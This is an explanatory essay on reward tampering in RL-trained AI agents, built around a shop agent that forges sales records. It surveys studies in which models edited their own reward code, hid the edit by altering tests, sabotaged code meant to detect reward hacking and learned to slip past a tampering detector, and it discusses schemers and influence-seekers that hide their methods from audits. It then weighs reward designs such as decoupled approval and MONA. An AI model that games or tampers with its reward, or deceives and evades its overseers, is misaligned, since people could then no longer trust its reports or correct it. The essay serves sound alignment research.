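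Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on getting the sum right. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Training had reinforced agreement with the suggestion because it coincided with correct answers often enough. The formula also implies that a trait that never appears cannot spread, which is the objection to premise 3 in mathematical form.

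*Physics of RL* applies similar reasoning to reward-seeking. It sorts attempts by whether the model reasons about reward before acting. If p is the probability that it does, then

expected reward = pS + (1 − p)L

where S is the average reward of attempts with such reasoning and L is the average reward of those without it. When S is larger than L, training raises p. This is slow at first if p is small, because few attempts contain the reasoning. Meanwhile, the other attempts are practising skills that work in this one environment, so L rises and may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. In a single environment, either can win.

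When a model trains in many environments, the result depends on what carries over between them. Suppose a tenth of each environment's push toward reasoning about reward carries over to every other environment, but skills specific to one environment don't carry over at all. With 100 environments, the push in each is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or about 11 times as strong as with one, while the specific skills improve no faster than before. In the post's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before reward-seeking dominates.

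The model depends on assumptions that *Physics of RL* itself calls strong and unrealistic, such as that attempts fall into only two kinds and that better task skills don't help a reward-seeker. Readers commenting on the post objected that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks but isn't reward-seeking, so wide usefulness alone does not favour thinking about graders. They also argued that if reward-seeking works only by drawing on task skills, training may do better to improve those skills directly.

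Fakeable measures give an advantage to agents that reason about reward. If a grader measures exactly what the designers want, an agent that thinks about customers can do as well as one that thinks about the grader. With the shop's dashboard, an agent that asks what counts as a sale can get more reward by inventing orders, which an agent thinking only about pans is less likely to discover. If developers train one policy on sales figures, exam results and patients' reports, each of which can be faked in a different way, the habit of asking what the grader counts could increase reward on all three.

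Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a more general framework for measuring how training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. One likely reason is that the model gets less practice in each environment, and so less chance to perfect a method that works only there. Developers vary training partly to stop a model from learning narrow tricks, but doing so may also encourage reward-seeking.

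### How far cheating spreads

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) was the first well-known experiment on whether gaming a reward leads to tampering with it. The researchers trained a model on a series of increasingly serious opportunities to game its reward, beginning with flattery about politics and ending with altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then tested it in a new environment where it could edit the code for its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%, and in 7 of these it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. A model without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts. Later training against flattery reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

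Tampering was very rare, and the researchers acknowledged that they had built a sequence of environments that made gaming unusually easy to learn. Edits in the final environment also had no effect on actual training. The result showed that tampering could appear without direct training on it, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used real coding environments from Anthropic's training. They first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on such tasks, then trained it in environments where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of cases. Preventing the cheating,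 giving the model varied safety training, or telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting each reduced the other misbehavior. The success of the last method suggests that this misbehavior came partly from how the model interpreted cheating.

In a 2026 experiment with Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, cheating spread much less to other kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers trained both models on varied coding environments with exploitable graders, without first teaching them any cheats, and the models learned a wide range of them. gpt-oss-120b even tampered with the test system, replacing a program the system relied on with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more in unfamiliar environments. But on six tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used for broader misbehaviour, their misbehaviour scores stayed near zero, except on one test, which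 Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training. Emphatic instructions never to cheat, added partway through training, suppressed the cheating only briefly and did not produce broader misbehaviour either.

The cheating also carried over unevenly. In a maze task, a model could have raised its score by finding the file containing its reward function, but it often did not look. The researchers concluded that training had taught a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, not a general drive for reward. That conclusion seems at odds with the large grader gap that Højmark and colleagues measured in a gpt-oss-120b reward hacker. Part of the explanation may be that a model can change its coding style without effort once it believes the grader rewards it, but has to search a maze for a weakness.

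The starting model also affects how readily cheating spreads. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. In its experiments, where models learned from examples, the tendency to cheat spread across problems much more readily in gpt-oss models than in the Qwen 3 family. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four flawed environments, one built around reward tampering, and found that they often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

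Good behaviour can spread too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models on realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, rewarding traits like truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The models improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the training areas, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on the smaller gpt-oss-20b but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

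A company could therefore train a shop agent on honesty as well as net sales, but nobody knows which would prevail when the two conflict. Higher scores on honesty tests would not settle this, because a model that has learned to produce whatever graders reward should also do well on those tests. For example, the late o3 checkpoint was far more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

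Cheating also persists in models that are close to release. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. This result does not show which part of OpenAI's training was responsible. It also covers cheating in general, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would falsify a business record.

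### From a false order to scheming

A *schemer* behaves well under observation as a strategy for pursuing hidden goals, which goes much further than forging orders and further than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives in between. A *fitness-seeker* wants to do well in the process that selects its behaviour, or something very close to that. One kind wants high reward in the current episode. Another, the *influence-seeker*, wants to be the model that developers keep using, even if it has to give up some reward now.

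Redwood Research proposes *honest tests* to tell some of these apart. Developers truthfully offer the model control of its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. In the shop, they might tell the agent that if it openly falsifies the dashboard, they will give it the highest possible reward for March and then replace it.

| What the agent has learned | If new software replaces the dashboard | If developers make the offer |
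|---|---|---|
| A trick: typing in false orders | The trick may stop working | The offer has no special appeal |
| Reward-seeking within the episode | It works out what the new software counts | It accepts, because only March matters to it |
| Influence-seeking | It works out what will keep it in use | It refuses, because it would lose its place |
| Scheming | It does whatever keeps people's trust | It refuses, unless accepting serves its hidden goal |

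These are idealised cases, and real models may mix them. An agent may also disbelieve the offer, particularly if developers have trained other models against the behaviour that such tests revealed. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes this difficulty with o3. People commonly reacted to o3's reasoning late in training by saying that it only wanted reward in the episode and so was less worrying. The post replies that "we can't tell what it is", because o3 responded to almost any interaction with long reasoning about what the environment was really testing. The grader gap can't resolve this uncertainty, since a schemer that wanted to survive training would also follow the grader.

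An embedded measurement could push an agent part of the way along this range, first by rewarding concealment. The shop's false order has to stay in the records until day 30, so an agent that also adjusts the stock count and prepares an answer for the manager will keep its reward more often than one that leaves a gap in the records. A sandboxed grader that checks only the final result gives no extra reward for keeping other records consistent.

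Training on a month's total sales could also reward lasting influence over records and the people who report on them. Suppose that on day 2 the agent spends time persuading the manager to let it edit the dashboard's settings. This costs $200 in sales but lets the agent add $50 a day to reported sales for the remaining 28 days, for a net gain of $1,200. Training on the month's total can therefore reinforce this plan, while a reward covering only day 2 would discourage it. If the owners measure sales over a longer period to stop the agent from drawing in next month's customers early, they also give it more time to benefit from controlling the records.

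Redwood Research also argues that an agent's chance of taking lasting control from people depends on the length of an episode, which it defines as the set of actions that share a reward. The chance is small over a few actions, but much larger if the agent regards its whole deployment as a single episode.

None of this requires a goal that extends beyond the episode. The agent could learn to keep records consistent as a routine, much as it learned to enter emailed orders. If it does seek reward, it may care only about March. It may still be able to edit the dashboard in April, and April's training may reinforce doing so, but the March update gives no credit for April's sales. A schemer would need an aim of its own that lasts through many updates, and would need to reason that behaving well now will protect that aim.

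Redwood Research argues that training might not preserve such reasoning. A schemer has to keep checking whether doing well still serves its long-term goal. During training the answer is always yes, so checking never improves its reward, and training might remove the habit, leaving a fitness-seeker. This is an argument about what training is likely to favour, not an observation, and Redwood Research accepts that schemers and fitness-seekers can behave almost identically in training.

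Fitness-seekers are safer than schemers in some respects. Different copies don't share a goal, so a reward-seeking agent that audits the shop would report another copy's forgeries if developers rewarded it for finding them. Such agents are also likely to reveal themselves early, because an agent that cares only about this month has no reason to wait for a better opportunity. An influence-seeker is more dangerous because it might wait, and as an auditor it might keep quiet about a copy's forgeries, since exposing them could lead developers to withdraw the model.

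Developers who discover forgery early could make matters worse by training against each instance they notice. They may end up with an agent that wants reward but hides its methods, an influence-seeker, or a schemer. Redwood Research describes three bad choices for a company in this position. It can use a model it knows is misaligned, keep training until the warning signs disappear, or fall behind its competitors. An embedded measurement narrows the choice further because the agent can alter the records that would reveal a problem.

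Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes another route that doesn't depend on training. A reward-seeker's aims may make little sense once nobody is rewarding it, and a copy that reflects on this, or receives a very ambitious task, might settle on a long-term goal. This would need to happen only once if that copy could influence others through shared notes or memory. A shop agent that leaves notes for the next month's copy could influence it this way, and the owners' audit of the sales figures doesn't cover those notes.

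## Reward designs meant to remove the incentive

If developers could build a reward that does not rise when the agent interferes with its measurement, premise 2 would fail. A model learns nothing from a false order that earns no reward, so developers would no longer have to catch every forgery before the update or worry about what else the model learns from forging. Everitt and colleagues describe several such designs, and other researchers have built and tested more. Most of them protect one link in the chain from the event to the reward and assume that the others hold.

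### Keeping today's rule

In *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent judges every plan by the reward rule it has now, even if the plan would change that rule. Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose this, in 2007, for programs that could rewrite all their own code.

Suppose that on day 10 the shop agent considers setting the dashboard to ignore refunds. The dashboard would then show $20,000 at the end of the month instead of $18,500. But the agent judges the plan by the rule in place on day 10, payments minus refunds. Under that rule the month is still worth $18,500, so the agent gains nothing by changing the formula.

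The design has two versions, which differ in which reward rule the agent assumes it will follow later. One version assumes it will follow whatever rule is in force at the time, so it has a reason to protect the present one. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, where the program starts out rewarding rocks by mistake, this agent avoids the user who would correct the mistake and keeps collecting rocks. The other version plans as if it would always follow today's rule. It therefore has no reason to prevent a correction or to make one itself, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

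Everitt and colleagues show that the second version has no instrumental goal to influence its rule if the rule depends only on the state of the world and is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If suppliers could read the shop agent's reward rule, for example, the agent might change the rule to win their trust.

None of this protects the sales record. In the equation R = F(M(S)), the design fixes F but leaves M open to tampering. If the agent enters 20 false orders, the day-10 rule adds up the payments in the records, subtracts the refunds and returns $19,500, so the agent is rewarded for the forgery without changing the rule. Similarly, a company that computes March's reward with a copy of the formula saved in February is protected against later changes to the formula but not against false records.

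A second design deals with reward rules that people adjust over time. Suppose the manager decides each month how heavily complaints should count against sales. The agent could persuade the manager that complaints hardly matter. A *counterfactual reward function* uses the rule the manager would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless routine, such as processing orders and sending a plain weekly list. Persuasion doesn't affect this hypothetical choice, so it doesn't increase the agent's reward.

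The agent has to predict the hypothetical choice, which it can do only if people's decisions follow stable patterns it can learn. It may also ignore good corrections. For example, if the agent stocks a line of pans that turns out to be defective, the manager may sensibly start counting returns more heavily. The shop would never have stocked those pans under the harmless routine, so the agent disregards the change.

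The method also can't replace a manager's rating of the month's work, because a prediction of how the manager would have rated the harmless routine contains no information about what the agent did. Even when the agent has the right rule, it applies that rule to records it can falsify.

### Looking past the record

Everitt and colleagues treat falsified inputs as a separate problem with its own solutions. The simplest is a *history-based reward*, which depends on everything the agent has seen and done, not only on the latest reading. In the grid with the fake diamonds, such a rule could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, walks right and stops, so an agent that detours to tape pictures to its camera would get nothing.

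A rule that specific is useless in practice, since anyone who could write it could program the solution directly. A looser rule is more promising for the shop. It could count an order only if the activity log contains a customer's email before it and a parcel after it. The agent might then write the email itself from an outside account, but a complete log would include the agent opening that account. The rule can therefore detect the trick, provided the agent can't edit the log and somebody has designed the rule to recognise it. With messages to the manager, the second condition is the harder one to meet, because people may disagree about whether a message was flattery even when the log contains every word.

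*Belief-based rewards*, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, are calculated from the agent's own beliefs about events. An agent that has forged 20 orders knows that nobody placed them, since it needs accurate beliefs to plan its stock. A reward based on those beliefs would count only the 400 real orders, whatever the dashboard showed. The same approach could work for a manager's report. An agent that has hidden late deliveries still knows about them, so the reward could be based on its beliefs instead of the manager's mistaken opinion.

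The agent's beliefs are hard to read. One version of a model might represent 90% confidence that an order is real as the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward rule built for the first version would encourage the opposite of what the developers want. The agent could also game the rule by entering states that the rule decodes incorrectly. And the design helps only with facts that the agent's observations sometimes reveal, because the agent has no reason to form beliefs about other facts.

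### Detecting altered measurements from inside the model

A language model has no labelled store of beliefs, so developers would have to find them among its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tested whether this is possible. They assumed developers have several measurements of the same outcome and a model that can predict all of them. In a *trusted* set of simple cases, people can be sure that nothing tampered with the measurements. In a larger *untrusted* set, some cases have good measurements because the outcome was good, and others because something altered every measurement. The task is to tell these two kinds of case apart without seeing the right answer for any untrusted case.

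One of their four datasets closely resembles the shop. It consists of stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI system that has to reach a profit target. In each story, an auditor visits the bank's website, telephones the bank and analyses the transactions. In one story, the system plans a fake bank website, a deceptive email to the auditor and a network of invented transactions. GPT-4 also supplied the auditor's findings and the answer to whether the money was really there. Of 3,825 training examples, 16% had good measurements and a real profit, and 13% had good measurements and no profit.

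The method that worked best on these stories looks for failed attempts to tamper. If the website shows a profit but the bank's staff deny it over the telephone, something has probably interfered with one of the two measurements. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to separate these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then used it to score cases where all the measurements agreed. In the shop, the inconsistent cases would be orders that appear on the dashboard but not in the bank's records.

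Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a random real success above a random fake one. On the stories, looking for failed attempts did clearly better than simple baselines, but much worse than a classifier trained on the right answers, which was nearly perfect. The method also helped on short programs that might remove a diamond from a vault, and on an artificial text-editing task. On the most realistic dataset, where the task was to tell whether a program that passes its tests is correct, the simple baselines beat the new methods.

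The researchers wrote the tampering into these datasets themselves, so the results do not show how well the methods would find tricks a model learned in training. Developers have since monitored activations during real training, as Anthropic did to look for grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8. But a model can be aware of its grader without tampering, and it may not think about a grader when forgery has become routine.

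### Asking about an action the agent did not take

The remaining designs change what people evaluate. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from *approval*, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. If the agent always receives a rating of the action it has just taken, it can still tamper, because an action that corrupts the rating also benefits from the corruption. *Decoupled approval* separates the two:

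1. The policy chooses an action to take.
2. Using the same probabilities, it independently chooses a second action, the *query*.
3. The agent carries out the first action, and the supervisor rates the second.
4. Training adjusts the probability of the query according to that rating, and does nothing about the action taken.

Suppose the supervisor rates honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the rating received. The policy tampers 10% of the time. In ordinary training, tampering receives 0 + 10 = 10 and honest work receives 1, so training favors tampering. In decoupled training, a query about either action has the same 10% chance of coinciding with tampering, which adds 1 to its average rating. Honest work then averages 2 and tampering averages 1, which preserves the supervisor's intended difference of 1.

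The general proof takes one line. If c is the corruption and k is the query, the expected effect of the corruption on the update is

E[c ∇ log π(k)] = E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)] = 0

The first step holds because the action that causes the corruption is independent of the query. The second holds because the action probabilities add up to 1, so raising every rating by the same amount favours no action on average.

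This relies on the strong assumption that tampering shifts the ratings of all queries equally. An agent that puts the shop's manager in a good mood might raise every rating equally, which would gain it nothing. But an agent that convinces the manager that placeholder orders are normal bookkeeping specifically raises the rating of the action it wants to repeat. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing*. They suspect that the method would still work if the policy rarely chose them, but they have not proved it.

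The method also can't use the shop's sales record as feedback, because the record only shows what happened after the action the agent took, not what would have happened after a different one. Someone therefore has to judge the query.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

The researchers tested decoupled approval in a three-dimensional simulated world designed for the purpose. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes this world, in which the distance between two blocks on the floor represents the number that the agent receives as feedback. The agent can push, carry or throw either block. Moving one corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later readings.

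Kumar and colleagues built this because ordinary simulators give the agent a reward that it can't touch. One real-world case they have in mind is an AI system that runs a trading firm and subtly alters how the firm's net profit is calculated. The owners could expose the error by selling everything the firm holds, but that costs too much to do often. Kumar and colleagues also expect tampering to be hard to avoid when the agent has to handle the measuring equipment to do its work, as it does with the order book in the shop.

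In the main test, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large one ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward, which the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |
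| Ordinary reward stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent with a secure reward gained nothing from disturbing the blocks but still did so in 6% of episodes. Decoupled approval therefore reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with no incentive. Most of the reduction came from replacing rewards with approval. An agent that considers only the rating of its next action won't cross a room to reach the blocks, though it does grab them if an apple is nearby. Decoupling then removed most of the remaining tampering. The last two rows are for one training algorithm, and with another, decoupling reduced tampering only from 26% to 12%.

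The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The researchers trained the detector on recordings of earlier agents, and it caught all tampering by a new agent of the same type. But when they trained an agent with the penalty, it learned to nudge each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Detectors that read a model's activations may face the same problem if developers use them as part of the reward. Uesato and colleagues suggest instead using a detector to decide whether to release a model.

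The approval in these experiments came from a neural network that had already learned the task with a secure reward. It rated actions accurately at each of about 100 million steps. No shop manager could do that, and a network could do it only if it first had a trustworthy way to learn what is good for the shop.

### Judging one step at a time

The myopia that kept the approval agents away from the blocks is the main idea of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training reinforces an early action if it leads to high rewards later, whether or not anybody understands why. MONA gives each step a reward of its own,

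reward for the step = immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later on. Training passes nothing back from later steps. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

In the example where the shop agent gives up some of day 2's sales to persuade the manager to let it edit the dashboard, MONA would base day 2's reward on that day's lower sales and the overseer's opinion of the agent's wish to do so. The false sales that follow would not affect day 2's reward.

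The clearest test is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera that watches the hole. The designers want the agent to push exactly one box into the hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in or after 50 steps. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole, and then pushing in the first. For example, it would earn 0.92 by pushing in one box in 8 steps, but 1.80 by blocking the camera and pushing in both in 20 steps.

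When the algorithm planned far enough ahead, the agent learned to block the camera. When it planned one step at a time with approval, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. Adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent do the task less reliably. Even with large errors, though, the researchers could choose a somewhat longer planning horizon at which the agent did well and didn't block the camera.

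The designers again calculated the approval from the policy they wanted, which they already had. The experiment therefore shows that training stops the agent from searching for the trick, but not that people could supply good enough forecasts. A second experiment used weaker approval. A small Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them, so it produced part of its own measurement. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training produced easy tests and bad code with high scores, while MONA, with the same checks, produced better code with lower scores.

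Changing how training assigns credit may not be enough without a new source of foresight. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models with up to 14 billion parameters on grid tasks with a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers want. Training widened the gap between the two, and neither finer credit assignment nor prompts that encouraged exploration closed it.

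MONA does not help with tampering that takes a single step. If the immediate reward includes the day's sales, the agent can increase its reward that same day by inventing an order. To prevent this, the developers would have to leave sales out of the reward and rely on the overseer's approval alone. The agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the step under review, though it no longer has a reason to spend weeks gaining the overseer's trust.

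Using the sales figure to calculate the approval can also bring back the incentive to tamper with it. Farquhar and colleagues tested something similar with simulated loan applications. A model summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary. The researchers set the correct answers to always match nationality and to match the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and MONA did not. But when the researchers based approval on whether a fixed copy of the model went on to make the correct decision, the hints returned.

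A prediction market could fail in the same way. The overseer might ask traders to forecast how each action would change the figure on the shop's month-end dashboard. Traders who noticed the agent preparing to forge orders would correctly predict a higher figure, so the overseer would approve the preparations.

### Letting users adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton prefer to keep real outcomes as the reward and let people influence which ones count. In their proposal, a neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a reward, combining whichever signals suit the user's goal. Users report how satisfied they are, and this feedback is used to tune the network so that it chooses better signals and corrects mistakes. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning from the world.

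Adjusting F from the owner's feedback is a reasonable answer to gaming. If the shop agent's exaggerated adverts lead to angry customers, the owner complains and the network starts to count returns. But this does little against tampering, because it leaves M unchanged. An owner who sees $19,500 on the dashboard is pleased and gives feedback that confirms sales as a good signal.

The proposal also adds a measurement that the agent can influence. Silver and Sutton describe two levels of optimisation, with user feedback as the top-level goal. The user's satisfaction then determines what the agent optimises at the lower level, and the agent can affect that satisfaction through its daily conversations with the user. The chatbot that learned to report failed bookings as successful was optimising this kind of feedback.

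Developers already correct faulty rewards by watching the agent for bad behaviour and changing the reward when they find it, as Cursor did twice with Composer. This works while they can see the fault and undo its effects. It fails when the agent's trick looks like success, and it comes too late if the agent's first serious misbehaviour is to take over the reward network.

A better answer is that an agent may not want to tamper even if it could. Many people who understand an addictive drug avoid it because they judge taking it by the values they have now, before the drug has changed them. An agent that has learned to value real sales might reject forgery for the same reason, much as an agent that judges plans by its current reward function rejects a change to that function. But this protects the shop only until the first time a forgery is rewarded, because the resulting update begins to change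 the values that kept the agent honest.

### What the designs give up

The designs that best withstand false records no longer let the record set the reward.

| Design | A false order | Pressure on a manager who reports | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function | Pays | Pays | The record or report |
| Counterfactual reward function | Pays | Fails if it aims to change the rule | The record, under a predicted rule |
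| History-based reward | Fails if the rule recognises it | Fails if the rule recognises it | A log of what the agent saw and did |
| Belief-based reward | Fails if developers can read beliefs | Fails if developers can read beliefs | The agent's own view of events |
| Decoupled approval | Has no effect on the rating | Fails if it raises all ratings equally | A judgement of a proposed action |
| MONA | Pays if the day's sales count | Pays within a single step | A forecast, plus any immediate reward |
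| User-adjusted reward | Pays until the user finds out | Pays | Signals that users' feedback selects |

Decoupled approval and MONA again rely on an overseer's advance judgement of actions, which rewarding real outcomes was supposed to replace. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the problem with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. One of its best moves looked like a blunder to leading players at the time, so an overseer who rated moves in advance would have discouraged it. In the shop, the agent might find that pans sell better at a higher price. If the owner expects the opposite, the owner will give the higher price low approval, and the resulting sales won't change that rating.

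The loss is smaller than it first appears, because people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have devised. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately measures how well an expert would do from each point onward, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. It can therefore improve on human performance, though probably by less than an agent that learns freely from outcomes. They don't recommend MONA for present systems, and think developers should try closer monitoring first.

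Approval also takes time. An overseer who spent one minute on each of the shop agent's 3,000 monthly actions would need 50 hours. A second model could do the rating, but it would be reading text that the agent wrote. Rating a whole day's work at once would take less time but give the agent more opportunity for tricks within the day. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can still judge accurately.

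Developers could try to recover some of the benefit of using outcomes by showing the overseer past results. If the owner sees that higher prices worked in earlier months, the owner's forecasts improve. But if the agent forged some of those results, the overseer learns to approve of whatever actions accompanied the forged results.

A developer who relies on human judgement gives up the most in a search for new materials, where the aim is to find what experts would not have predicted, but there the developer can keep each sample and test it again. The developer gives up the least where the measurement was a manager's opinion from the start, though the agent can still influence whoever gives the approval. The shop's owners could train on approval and use sales figures checked with the bank only to choose which version of the agent to keep. Choosing between a few versions a year would still favour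 any that inflate the sales figure, but far more weakly than updating the agent on that figure after every batch of episodes.
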